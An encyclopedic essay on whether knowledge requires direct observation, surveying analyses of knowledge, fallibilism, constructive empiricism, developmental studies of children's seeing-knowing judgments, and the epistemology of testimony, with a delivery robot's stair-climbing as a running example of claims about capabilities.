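# Whether Knowledge Requires Direct Observation, and What Can Be Known About Unobserved and Future Capabilities

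## What does it take to know something?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, how people acquire it, and how far it extends. One of its questions is whether a person can know something that nobody has directly observed. To observe a fact directly is to perceive it, or an event that displays it, with one's own senses. Nobody has seen the centre of the Earth or next year's harvest, yet people make confident claims about both, and some of those claims look like knowledge.

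The question matters in arguments about capabilities, meaning what a system can do as distinct from what it does on a given occasion. Some people say that a machine could do a job it has never tried, or that no machine will ever do it, and others reply, "You can't possibly know that." Whether that reply is fair depends on what knowledge requires. Most recent disputes of this kind are about artificial intelligence.

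The knowledge at issue is propositional, which means knowing that something is the case, such as that a friend is a musician. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets aside acquaintance, such as knowing the friend or knowing Vancouver, as a different thing. Knowing whether a shop is open is propositional, since it means knowing that it is open or knowing that it isn't.

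### Truth, belief and justification

Knowledge is factive, which means that people can know only what is true. Nobody knows that eighty-four is a prime number, because it isn't one. Suppose spectators are sure that a team far behind will lose, but it wins in the final seconds. In everyday speech, some people would still say that the spectators "knew" it would lose. Most epistemologists treat this as exaggeration. Allan Hazlett takes such talk at face value and argues that the verb "to know" is not factive, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge*, even he accepts that the state of knowledge requires truth. So a forecaster whose forecast turns out to be false did not know it would come true, however good the evidence was.

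A claim can be true without anyone knowing that it is. If someone flips a coin and never checks it, the coin may still have landed heads. Similarly, a machine may have an ability that nobody has tested.

Knowing something also requires a fairly strong belief in it. A fan who puts the home team's chance of winning at 80 percent has a high credence (a degree of confidence, measured from 0 to 1) but does not believe outright that the team will win. Outright belief is closer to being sure. A few philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described a quiz contestant who correctly gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth I's death, thinks the answer is only a guess, and gets most such questions right. Radford held that the contestant knows the date without believing it. Opponents reply either that the contestant tacitly believes it or that the answer is too hesitant to count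 as knowledge.

True belief is still not enough for knowledge. If William becomes convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he made a lucky guess. Plato's example was a jury that reaches the right verdict because a lawyer has tricked it. The Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* recounts that in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates says knowledge differs from correct opinion in "being tied down". Modern philosophers call the tie justification, and most of them don't require the believer to have argued for the belief. Most people know that five plus five is ten, even though they could not defend that belief.

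According to the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, a person S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and S is justified in believing that P.

### Gettier's case and the attempted repairs

Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that a person can have a justified true belief without having knowledge. In his example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and deduces from this that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

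In fact Smith will get the job, and he unknowingly has ten coins in his pocket. So the deduced belief is true. It is also justified, if people can be justified in believing something false and in believing whatever they correctly deduce from it. But Smith doesn't know that the belief is true, because he based it on the coins in Jones's pocket, while the coins in his own pocket make it true.

The flaw in this belief doesn't depend on its being about the future. Gettier's second case has the same flaw, and it is about who owns a Ford and where a friend is at present.

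An obvious repair is to require that the person not reason from anything false. This fails because some cases involve no reasoning. Suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog there. He is looking at a perfect robot replica, but a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. James has good grounds for his belief, but it is true only by luck. Three other repairs have had more influence.

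Reliabilism replaces justification with a condition on how the belief was formed. In its simplest form, S knows that P if and only if P is true, S believes that P, and a reliable cognitive process produced the belief. Seeing a cup at arm's length is a reliable process, unlike wishful thinking. Alvin Goldman, who set out the theory in a 1979 paper on justified belief, did not require the believer to have any argument or reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), a reliable process can produce some false beliefs, but well over half of the beliefs it produces should be true. Laurence BonJour objected with the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. When clairvoyance leads Norman to believe that the President is in New York, his belief comes from a reliable process, yet most people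 hesitate to call it justified.

Robert Nozick proposed a different test in 1981. A person's belief is sensitive if and only if they would not hold it if it were false. A man's belief that he has hands is sensitive, since he would notice if he lost them. Nozick had to add that the person must form the belief by the same method in both cases, because a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well knows that he is, even if the family would have told her he was well had he been ill, and she would have believed them.

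Sensitivity is a demanding condition for beliefs about unobserved facts. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* repeats an example in which someone leaves a glass of iced lemonade on a patio for four hours in 95-degree heat. That person knows, without looking, that the ice has melted. But if the ice had not melted, because somebody had moved the glass to the fridge, the person would still believe that it had. The belief is insensitive because it is based on what heat does to ice, not on information from that glass. Many beliefs about unobserved things are insensitive for the same kind of reason. Most epistemologists now reject the condition, though mainly because it also has the odd result that a man can know that he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a perfect illusion.

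A condition called safety has largely taken its place. S's belief that P is safe if and only if P is true in all nearby possible situations in which S believes that P. Most defenders now count only situations in which S forms the belief in the same way. A safe belief, in other words, could not easily have been wrong. The belief about the ice is safe if nobody was around who might have moved the glass. The difficulty is deciding which situations count as nearby. Juan Comesaña imagines a party host who has told Judy to give every guest the same directions, which are correct, but to arrange for the party to move if she sees Michael. One guest very nearly comes dressed as Michael. Judy's directions could easily have misled that guest, yet the guest seems to know where the party is. Safety is also not enough for knowledge, because a belief that could not easily have been false is safe even if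 it came from an astrologer.

Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that adding conditions was hopeless. For any extra condition that a false belief could meet, one can find a justified false belief that meets it, then change the story so that the belief is true by luck. Timothy Williamson went further and proposed that knowledge cannot be analyzed into simpler parts, though he still holds that whatever a person knows, they believe safely.

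No analysis of knowledge is generally accepted, but most require a true belief whose truth is not a matter of luck. None of these conditions requires having observed the fact. A simple causal theory comes closest to requiring observation, since it holds that the fact that P must cause the belief that P. This theory would rule out knowledge of the future, because tomorrow's events do not cause today's beliefs.

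### The demand for certainty

People who say "you can't know that" often mean only that the other person might be wrong. Fallibilism is the view that this is no obstacle. Adam Leite, in *Fallibilism*, formulates it as follows: for some P, a person can know that P even though the person could have had exactly the same justification if P had been false. The opposing view, infallibilism, requires grounds that guarantee the truth of the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* lays out where that requirement leads:

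1. A belief is knowledge only if its justification is conclusive.
2. No belief has conclusive justification.
3. So no belief is knowledge.

The argument is valid, and it applies to the present and the past as much as to the future. Most people know who the President is, but their evidence does not rule out that the President died in the last five minutes. A driver who parked half an hour ago knows where the car is, although thieves sometimes steal cars. Someone who read in the newspaper that the Broncos won knows that they won, although newspapers print mistakes and people remember events that never happened. Even someone looking straight at a thing can be wrong about it, as the robot dog example shows.

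So if the mere possibility of error rules out knowledge of the future, it also rules out knowledge of parked cars and yesterday's scores. Treating the future differently requires some other reason, and there may be one.

An infallibilist can resist the second premise. John McDowell has argued that people do have conclusive grounds for some beliefs about the world. If someone sees that there is a table in the room, for example, it follows that there is a table. Leite doubts that this helps much, because the sceptic will ask what conclusive ground the person has for thinking that they really see a table.

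Much of the appeal of infallibilism comes from the saying that if you know, you can't be wrong. Fallibilists accept this if it means that, necessarily, whatever a person knows is true, but not if it means that the person's grounds must guarantee the truth. A harder problem for fallibilists is that "I know it's raining, but I might be mistaken" sounds like a contradiction. Some answer that the sentence can be true even though nobody could sensibly say it, like "It's raining, but I don't believe it." Others say that it is false, because "I might be mistaken" means that nothing the speaker knows rules out the error, and a speaker who knows that it is raining knows something that rules it out.

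Someone who knows something on fallible grounds may be unable to prove it. Suppose a student has studied hard, felt confident in the exam and done well in similar ones. If the belief "I passed" is true, those grounds may be enough to make it knowledge. But they do not guarantee that it is true, so the student will be reluctant to say "I know" until the results arrive. Similarly, a careful forecaster may already know what will happen but have no way of proving it.

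Some philosophers hold that whether someone knows something depends partly on the practical stakes. Jason Stanley gives a pair of stories about Hannah, who wants to make a deposit at her bank. In one, she says she knows the bank will be open on Saturday because she was there on a Saturday two weeks before. In the other, the deposit is urgent because a bill is about to fall due, and she takes the claim back, though her evidence is the same. Stanley concludes that knowing is harder when more depends on being right. Critics think they can explain why Hannah takes the claim back without accepting that conclusion, and the question is unsettled.

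### Routes to a belief, and ways of losing it

Gettier's Smith used the three main routes to a belief. Counting the coins was observation. Taking the president's word was testimony, which is anything a person says or writes that someone takes as a reason to believe. Working out that the successful man has ten coins was inference. An inference need not be a strict deduction. In Leite's example, someone believes there are moles in the yard because the lawn is in a sorry state, which is an inference from an effect to an unseen cause.

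The principle for deduction is called closure. In John Hawthorne's version, if a person knows that P, competently deduces Q from P, comes to believe Q on that basis, and still knows that P throughout, then the person knows that Q. A professor who counts twelve colleagues at a meeting that needs ten for a quorum can come to know by deduction that there is a quorum.

Nozick and Fred Dretske both denied closure, though it is hard to see how it could fail. In Dretske's example, a visitor at a zoo sees a zebra and knows that it is one. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule disguised as a zebra. But the visitor has not checked for a disguise, and a well-disguised mule would look exactly the same. Dretske concluded that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra but does not know that it is not a disguised mule. Defenders of closure often reply that the visitor knows both, perhaps from general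 information about how zoos behave. The parked car raises the same puzzle, since if it is in its spot, nobody has stolen it, and lotteries raise the puzzle in a purer form.

A belief can also lose its justification, and information that takes it away is called a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the belief is false. For example, Mary thinks she sees a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater removes the belief's support without giving a reason to think that the belief is false. A visitor to a factory sees red widgets on the assembly line and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is now weak evidence that they are.

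Many epistemologists think that a fact can defeat a person's knowledge even if the person has never heard of it, but they have to make an exception for misleading facts. If a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom's mother, a compulsive liar, is telling people elsewhere that his twin did it, the witness still seems to know who took the book.

### Four claims about a system

Consider a delivery robot and the ability to climb stairs. Someone might claim that the robot has this capability, that it lacks it, that it will acquire it, or that it will never acquire it. Write C(t) for "the robot can climb stairs at time t", and let 0 stand for the present. The claims then have these forms:

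| Claim | Logical form |
|---|---|
| It has the capability | C(0) |
| It lacks the capability | not C(0) |
| It will acquire the capability | not C(0), and C(t) for some later t |
| It will never acquire the capability | not C(t), for t = 0 and every later t |

The differences affect what could count as evidence. Watching the robot climb one flight is strong evidence that it can. Watching it fall once is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the stairs may have been wet or the battery low. The prediction that it will learn to climb can't rest on an observed climb, so it needs other support, such as the maker's plans or the record of earlier models. If that prediction has no deadline, waiting may prove it right but can't prove it wrong. A single climb would refute the claim that the robot will never climb stairs, but no number of years without one would establish it.

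The meaning of "it" also matters. "This robot will never climb stairs" concerns one machine, which its owner may scrap next year. "No robot will ever climb stairs" concerns every robot anyone will ever build, and evidence for the first claim may not support the second.

Closure connects two of the four claims. As the table uses the words, "never" implies "not now". If closure holds, someone who knows that the robot will never climb stairs, and deduces from this that it can't climb them today, knows that too. In that case, someone who makes the deduction but still doesn't know whether the robot can climb stairs today doesn't know that it never will.

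## Does knowing a fact require having observed it?

Suppose nobody has seen the delivery robot climb stairs. Nobody can observe that it never will, either. People who deny that anyone could know what the robot can or can't do often rely on a rule about observation. The rule has a strong form and a weak form, and an argument for the weak form may not support the strong one.

Under the strong requirement, a person knows a fact only if they have directly observed it themselves. Under the weak requirement, a person's knowledge must ultimately rest on something that somebody has observed, but this need not be the fact itself. For example, someone who leaves a glass of iced lemonade out in the heat and sits indoors has not seen the ice melt, so under the strong requirement they cannot know that it has melted. Under the weak requirement they can, because their belief rests on people having often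 seen ice melt in the heat.

If the strong requirement is correct, nobody alive knows that Rome had emperors, that the Earth has a core, or when their own birthday is. Nobody knows any general truth about the world either, such as that everyone dies, since a person can see only some people die.

### Plato's jury

The classic argument for the strong requirement is Plato's jury example in the *Theaetetus* (201a–c). Theaetetus has proposed that knowledge is true judgment, and Socrates replies with a counterexample from the law courts. Skilled speakers persuade a jury that a robbery or an assault took place, but the water clock that times their speeches leaves them too little time to teach the jurors what happened. Socrates says that if the jurors reach the right verdict, they judge correctly, but without knowledge, about something that only an eyewitness can know.

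Socrates needs the example only to refute Theaetetus. It supports the strong requirement only if the witness knows, and the jurors don't, *because* the witness saw the crime. But the jurors also had to rely on a hurried speech from someone who wanted to win. If a slower and more honest trial could have given them knowledge, then seeing the crime was not necessary. Socrates says that the jurors had too little time, but also that only an eyewitness can know, in which case no amount of time would be enough. Plato does not explain how these two claims fit together. Socrates also isn't equating knowledge with perception, since he argues against that view earlier in the dialogue.

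Suppose instead that the jurors have fingerprints, bank records and the stolen money from the defendant's house, while the eyewitness saw only a figure run past at night. Many people would now say that the jurors know who did it and that the witness doesn't. Plato's jurors may therefore have lacked knowledge because they lacked good grounds, which an eyewitness often, but not always, has.

### Russell on reaching things never met

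The English philosopher Bertrand Russell explained how people can think about things they have never encountered. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he distinguished knowledge by acquaintance from knowledge by description. People are acquainted with whatever they are directly aware of, without any inference. By this strict standard, someone who sees and touches a table is acquainted with a patch of colour and a feeling of hardness, which Russell called sense-data, but not with the table. They know the table only by description, as the physical object that causes those sense-data.

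A description of this kind has the form "the so-and-so". Russell analyzed "the F is G" as true if and only if exactly one thing is F and that thing is G. A person can therefore understand and believe such a sentence without having met the thing or being able to identify it. Russell's examples include the man in the iron mask and the candidate who will get the most votes. Gettier's Smith had a belief of this sort about "the man who will get the job".

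Russell thought that people can understand a proposition only if they are acquainted with all of its parts. This resembles the weak requirement, but it concerns understanding, and Russell held that people can be acquainted with memories and with general qualities such as whiteness. Russell's requirement still allows people to think about things far outside their own experience by describing them, which he took to be the main use of descriptions. But people can think about something without knowing much about it. Anyone can understand the phrase "the first robot to climb Mount Everest", for example, but the phrase provides no evidence that there will be such a robot.

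If Russell is right that people perceive only sense-data, the strong requirement rules out knowledge of tables as well as of ancient Rome. Defenders of the requirement need to say that people perceive tables, even though they see only one side of a table at a time.

### Whether anyone could know the strong requirement

The strong requirement, O, is a claim about every person and every fact, so one can ask whether it meets its own standard. Suppose someone knows O.

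1. Knowledge is factive, so O is true.
2. If O is true, people have perceived every fact that they know.
3. So this person has perceived that O is true.
4. But nobody can perceive that, because O covers people not yet born and facts nobody has come across.

Supposing that someone knows O leads to a contradiction, so nobody knows O. This does not prove O false, since there may be truths that nobody can know. But someone who tells a forecaster that nobody can know what they haven't seen is asserting something that, by that standard, they do not know themselves.

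A defender could say that O is a truth about the concept of knowledge, which people grasp by reflection as they grasp arithmetic. O would then have to exempt conceptual truths and apply only to contingent facts, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. That version is consistent, but it needs an argument, and ordinary usage counts against it, because people say without hesitation that they know their own birthdays. A defender could also recommend O as a rule of caution, which could be useful without being true, but O forbids so much that few people could live by it.

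### Constructive empiricism

Empiricism is the tradition in philosophy that gives experience a special authority over beliefs about the world. Its most discussed recent version is the constructive empiricism of Bas van Fraassen, who set it out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, one can lay out the view in steps:

1. Science aims to produce theories that are empirically adequate.
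2. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true.
3. A thing is observable if there are circumstances in which people would observe it, with their unaided senses, were it present to them.
4. Accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing oneself to working with it.
5. So a scientist can accept a theory without believing what it implies about unobservable things.

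A physicist can therefore accept atomic theory and talk about electrons while remaining undecided about whether they exist. Realists, who hold that science aims at the whole truth, think Robert Millikan discovered the charge of the electron in his experiment. Van Fraassen says Millikan found a regularity in observable events and filled in a number that the theory had left blank.

The main attraction of the view is that it requires less belief. Every true theory is empirically adequate, but a false theory can be too, so a theory is at least as likely to be adequate as to be true. Both beliefs go beyond the evidence, but van Fraassen argues that believing a theory is adequate does not oblige anyone to believe it is true.

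Hilary Putnam argued for realism by saying that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not true. Van Fraassen replied that theories compete and only those that fit the observable regularities survive, so their success should not surprise anyone. He also pointed out that false theories can explain things well, as Newton's did with the tides and Bohr's with the light from hydrogen. The best explanation anyone has thought of may also be a bad one.

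Constructive empiricism is a poor basis for telling people what they can't know. It concerns the aim of science, so someone can hold it and still believe in electrons. *Expanding the Empirical Realm* cites Bradley Monton and van Fraassen for the same point, that the view has no consequences for what people can and cannot know.

The other feature is that "observable" includes things nobody has observed. The moons of Jupiter count as observable because a traveller who went there would see them, and a robot's first climb up a staircase is observable whether or not it has happened yet. An empirically adequate theory must be right about every observable event, including future events and events that nobody will witness. Gideon Rosen noted that the evidence to date does not favour the claim that a theory fits all observable events over the more modest claim that it fits those observed so far. Critics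 have asked why an empiricist should believe the bolder claim. Monton and van Fraassen answered that if science aimed only at truth about what people have already observed, there would be no scientific reason to run an experiment that produced something new. So even van Fraassen does not ask scientists to believe only what somebody has seen.

### From windows to microscopes

Constructive empiricism needs a distinction between seeing something and inferring it from an instrument. Grover Maxwell had argued in 1962, in *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities*, that there is no sharp distinction. People look at things through empty space, a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a powerful one, and each step in this series is small. Any point where seeing stops and inferring begins looks arbitrary, and an arbitrary line seems a poor guide to what exists.

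Van Fraassen accepts that the line is vague but thinks it useful, since there are clear cases on both sides. Hacking recounts in *Microscopes* that van Fraassen also sees a break in Maxwell's series. A person can open the window and look at the fir tree, and can walk up to at least some of the things that binoculars show, but no one can see a blood platelet with the naked eye. Hacking seems to doubt the binoculars example, since bird watchers often cannot walk up to the birds they see.

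Paul Churchland asked why the line between observable and unobservable things should matter so much. People can change where they are but not how big they are, and he thought this was only an accident of human biology. He imagined humanlike creatures born with an electron microscope attached to the left eye. They would say they see viruses, though a human looking into an electron microscope is in much the same position. Van Fraassen answered that it depends on whether people admit these creatures to their own community of inquirers. Viruses become observable if they do, and otherwise the creatures are just reliable instruments. To Churchland this would seem to concede the point, because a decision about membership can't affect whether viruses exist. But van Fraassen never claimed that it could. He means his distinction to guide belief, and he sees nothing odd in letting the limits of human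 experience do that.

Ian Hacking's own argument starts from a machine that makes metal grids of one shape in smaller and smaller sizes. The largest are visible to the naked eye, but the smallest can be seen only under a microscope, where they turn out to have the same shape as the rest. Many kinds of microscope, which work by unrelated physical processes, give the same result. Hacking asked whether anyone could seriously suppose that this was "some gigantic coincidence".

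A made-up example shows why the agreement looks so convincing. Suppose each of three kinds of microscope had a one in ten chance of showing a tiny grid when there was none. If their errors were independent, the chance that all three would show one would be one in a thousand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies from van Fraassen. First, when Hacking says that we made the grid that way, he assumes that the machine succeeded, which is what is in dispute. Second, the argument from agreement works only if persistent similarities must have a true explanation, which van Fraassen denies. He compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow, which everyone can see and photograph even though there is no coloured arch at any particular place in the sky. We can check a tree's reflection in a pond by looking at the tree, but we cannot check a microscope's image by looking at the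 organism without the microscope. Alspector-Kelly objected that we cannot check ordinary eyesight this way either, since no one can step outside their own visual experience to compare it with the tree.

These replies show that someone can stay undecided about the tiny grid without contradicting themselves, but not that people who believe in it lack knowledge. A fallibilist can hold that those people know the grid exists, since only a very strange coincidence would make them wrong.

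### Bird's dilemma and Norton's answer

In *Against Empiricism*, Alexander Bird argues that many philosophers of science are realists about scientific theories and also, at least implicitly, empiricists, and that these views are incompatible. He thinks empiricism is attractive because of internalism, the view that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer on reflection. On reflection, a person can tell what they seem to see but not what hidden causes produced the experience. Bird argues that realism requires giving up internalism. He also rejects instrumentalism, which treats theories as mere tools for prediction. So he concludes that a consistent empiricist should be a complete sceptic about science, and that anyone who thinks science has discovered things should reject empiricism. He adds that scientific practice also appears to conflict with empiricism.

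The argument depends heavily on the link between empiricism and internalism. An empiricist could avoid it by finding another reason to give experience its authority, and Norton (2026) offers one in *small-e empiricism*. Norton divides traditional, or "Big-E", empiricism into two claims. The first is that people can learn contingent facts only from experience. The second is that they can learn nothing from experience beyond its own content, so the rest of a theory is only a device for connecting experiences. Norton keeps only the first claim.

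He also changes what counts as experience. On his account, experience gets its authority from a continuous physical process that connects people with the thing they are studying, not from any special power of human eyes or minds. Both radar receivers and eyes can be part of such a process. Reliabilists would welcome this account, since it doesn't require the believer to be able to inspect the process from the inside. If the account works, Bird's link between empiricism and internalism fails.

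Norton's *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2024) illustrates the idea with Edwin Hubble's evidence that distant galaxies are moving away. Light leaves a galaxy with bright or dark lines at frequencies characteristic of the matter there. As the light travels, the expansion of space shifts the lines toward the red. A telescope on Earth collects the light, and an instrument splits it and records the lines on a photographic plate.

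Astronomers then reason backward from the plate. They use the spacing of its lines to infer the frequencies of the light that arrived. Because a whole set of familiar lines has shifted together, they infer that the light set out with the lines in their usual places. They infer the galaxy's speed from the size of the shift, and they infer from the galaxies they have measured that the others are receding as well.

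Each step could go wrong. Hubble misjudged the distances to the galaxies because he relied on mistaken assumptions about Cepheid variables, stars that astronomers use to judge distance. Later astronomers retraced the steps and corrected the error. Norton considers such fallibility harmless if the support is strong. He also warns against declaring things unknowable too early, as the philosopher Auguste Comte did with the chemistry of the Sun.

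Norton's account rejects the strong requirement and amends the weak one in two ways. The amended requirement applies only to contingent facts, so the truths of arithmetic are no objection to it, and it counts observations made with instruments. The account doesn't provide a physical connection with the future, because no light reaches us from the future. Beliefs about what will happen, like beliefs about the galaxies Hubble had not measured, depend on the final step, from cases people have examined to cases they haven't, which Hume's problem of induction calls into question.

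Norton presents his view as what working scientists already think, but the evidence on that is less clear than he suggests. James Beebe and Finnur Dellsén surveyed scientists in a study published in 2020. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they suggest that scientists' attitudes largely fit van Fraassen's account of what science aims at and what accepting a theory involves. Even so, scientists could be wrong about what their evidence supports.

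### Whether the weak requirement passes its own test

Van Fraassen has doubts about turning empiricism into a doctrine. In 1985 he wrote that experience is the only legitimate source of information about the world. But in *Against Transcendental Empiricism*, he argues that a slogan he had used himself, "Experience is our one and only source of information", can't be the belief that makes someone an empiricist.

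He gives two arguments. The first concerns the empiricist's ideal of a rational person, who believes only accepted science, personal observations, testable conjectures and whatever follows from these. The slogan is not a truth of logic, so if such a person can respectably believe it, it must be a claim on which science permits disagreement. Another equally rational person may then deny it. But empiricists wanted to use the slogan to show that their opponents were unreasonable, and they can't if reasonable people are free to reject it.

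In the second argument, van Fraassen considers how anyone could test the slogan. He imagines putting a man called Peter in a cage with elephants. If Peter comes out knowing no more about elephants than before, this shows only that sitting in a cage is a bad way to learn about them, and the investigators learned that from experience. Next, Peter goes into a sensory deprivation tank and comes out with much more accurate opinions about elephants. This doesn't refute the slogan either, because his opinions become information only when somebody finds that they match the facts, which requires observing both Peter and elephants. Favourable results couldn't confirm the slogan, because a scientific study admits only observational data and so can't show that observation is the only source of data. Van Fraassen concludes that empiricism is a stance, meaning an attitude or commitment, such as admiration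 for science and impatience with explanations that postulate hidden realities.

Norton defends the claim as a truth about the world and appeals to the historical record. Albert Einstein, for example, hoped that mathematical simplicity would lead him to the laws of a unified field theory. Norton argues that such methods have only confirmed results that experience had already established, and that science has found no physical channel through which they could do more. He also accepts that his view supports itself. Telescopes help establish the theory of light, and the theory of light explains why telescopes can be trusted.

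Van Fraassen's complaint still partly applies. If historians count a result as secure only once observation has secured it, no other source could ever come first. But someone who accepts the weak requirement can at least have evidence for it, because observations of particular cases can support a general claim. No one could know that the strong requirement is true by its own standard, however much evidence they had.

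### Children and the puppet

Some evidence suggests that young children apply something like an observation requirement when they judge what other people know. Beate Sodian and Heinz Wimmer published the best-known experiments in 1987, and *Problems with the Seeing = Knowing Rule* (Friedman, Griffin and colleagues, 2003) describes the design. A child and an observer both saw a transparent container of balls, all the same colour. The experimenter told the observer that one ball would go into a bag, and the ball went in while the observer was away. When the observer came back, the child had to say whether the observer knew the ball's colour.

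The observer could work out the ball's colour, since every ball was the same colour, yet children under 6 said that the observer did not know it. The same children drew the inference correctly when they took the observer's place, so they could learn things by inference before they credited other people with knowledge gained that way.

Some psychologists explained this by proposing that young children follow a rule that seeing something or being told about it leads to knowledge and nothing else does. This rule is looser than the strong requirement because it also counts what people hear from others. Friedman and colleagues doubt that children follow even this rule. In a related experiment by Sodian, the observer hears that a piece of chocolate is in the red drawer, but there are two red drawers. Children up to about 6 say that the observer knows where it is. In both experiments the observer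 hears something and doesn't see the object hidden, but the children give opposite answers. Friedman and colleagues suggest instead that young children are bad at judging how much someone can learn from a message.

Their own study involved 72 children, with 24 each at ages 3, 4 and 5. In one task a puppet watched a toy car go under one box and then under another, left the room briefly, and returned. The puppet had seen everything, so it knew where the car was. In two other tasks a puppet missed the car's move. The main analysis covered the 29 children who had passed checks on their attention and understanding. Only 6 answered correctly in all three tasks, while 15 said every time that the puppet didn't know where the car was, even when it had seen everything. A child who firmly believed that seeing gives knowledge would have said that the puppet knew in that task.

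Researchers also disagree about the age at which children begin to understand that people can know things by inference. In *When Do Children Begin to Understand Logical Inference*, Keenan et al. (1994) questioned the estimate of about 6 years. In *Young children's understanding of other people's inferences*, Varouxaki and Freeman (1998) found estimates between 4 and 6 in earlier research. Other results suggest a later age. In *Understanding Inference as a Source of Knowledge*, Pillow, Hill and Boyce (2000) asked children how certain a puppet was of a toy's colour after it had looked, inferred the colour or guessed. Most 8- and 9-year-olds rated the puppet as more certain after looking or inferring than after guessing, but most 4- to 6-year-olds did not.

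The younger children in that study treated looking as no better a source of knowledge than inference, so their answers don't support the strong requirement. If children do start out with a simple rule about seeing and knowing, they give it up as they learn how other people find things out. Adults readily say that the observer knows the colour of the ball in the bag, though they too can be reluctant to say that someone knows something when the evidence is purely statistical.

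## Can another person's word give knowledge?

The observer who worked out the colour of the ball in the bag relied on testimony as well as inference. The experimenter had said that one of the balls would go into the bag, and if that had been a lie, the observer's conclusion might have been wrong. Most of what people know also depends on testimony. They learn their own birthdays from parents and official records, and nearly everything they know about ancient Rome from books.

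In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed some of his beliefs for which he had no evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He wrote that he could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them.

The strong requirement rules out all knowledge from testimony, while the weak one allows it as long as the testimony goes back to somebody's observations. Hardwig similarly says that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence, because people can't establish a fact just by finding out what others believe about it.

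Few philosophers accept the strong requirement here. C. A. J. Coady, whose 1992 book revived the subject, pointed out that people often support a claim by naming who told them, and that this can be as good an answer as having seen it themselves. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers agree that testimony is an important source of knowledge and argue mainly about how and when people learn from it.

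### Earned trust and default trust

In *Of Miracles* (1748), David Hume argues that trust in testimony has to come from experience, because people can see no necessary connection between a report and the fact it describes. They trust witnesses only because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and that most people have decent memories and are ashamed when caught lying. Hume concludes that their trust should vary with the circumstances. He lists several grounds for suspicion, such as witnesses who contradict each other, are few, or have an interest in what they say.

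Hume also thought surprising claims need stronger testimony. He says an Indian prince who had never seen water freeze reasoned justly when he refused to believe the first reports of frost. But the prince was wrong, because his experience came from a warm climate.

Philosophers call Hume's position reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines it by two conditions. A hearer has justification for believing what a speaker says if and only if:

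1. The hearer has positive reasons to think that the testimony is reliable, and these reasons don't themselves rest on testimony.
2. The hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning one that other information hasn't cancelled out.

Global reductionists think the hearer needs reasons to believe that testimony in general is reliable. Coady objected that nobody could collect such reasons without relying on testimony. Someone who wants to check what Alice said may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill is honest. Nobody has the time to confirm enough reports in person. The reliability of testimony also varies too much by topic to be judged as a whole, since people are usually right about which music they like and less often right about politics.

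Local reductionists require only that the listener have reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. If a friend has announced new puppies before, and each time there was a puppy in the house, the listener has good reason to believe the next announcement. This requirement is easier to meet, but still hard for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel, or a three-year-old listening to a parent. Both seem to learn something, although neither has much evidence about the speaker's honesty.

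The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid gave the opposing account in 1764. It rests on two natural principles, which Diller (2010) quotes in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*. The first is that people tend to speak the truth, so that even great liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The second is that people tend to believe what others tell them, and that children do so without limit until they meet with deceit. Anti-reductionists, including Coady, hold that people are also entitled to believe what others tell them without positive reasons, as long as there is no undefeated reason for doubt.

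This makes it easy to explain what the traveller and the child learn, but it may permit too much. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt this, but believing it seems irrational because there is no reason to believe it, since nobody knows whether aliens keep honest diaries or write fiction.

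Elizabeth Fricker attacked the default right for this reason in *Against Gullibility* (1994), describing it as a right to assume, without evidence, that any given speaker is trustworthy. She argued that hearers should instead monitor speakers for signs of dishonesty or incompetence, using background knowledge as well. In later work she exempted young children from this requirement.

Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, used psychological research on lie detection to argue that people monitor speakers so poorly that doing so is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. If so, Fricker's requirement adds effort without adding accuracy. Her defenders can answer that the experiments mostly test whether people can spot a liar from behaviour, whereas in ordinary life hearers also know something about the speaker's position and motives. That answer is most convincing for technical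 claims, because someone reading a company's report can't observe the writer's behaviour but can still ask who wrote it and what they stood to gain.

### The creationist teacher

Lackey's best-known example concerns Stella, a creationist who teaches fourth grade. She acknowledges that the evidence against creationism is overwhelming and that her belief rests on faith. But she thinks a teacher has a duty to present whatever the evidence best supports, so after some research she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her and seem to know this as a result, even though Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it herself.

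Anti-reductionists can agree that the pupils know, since the pupils have no reason to doubt their teacher. Reductionists can agree too, if children of nine or ten have noticed that what teachers say usually turns out to be right. If they haven't, reductionists have to deny that the pupils know, which is the same problem they have with three-year-olds.

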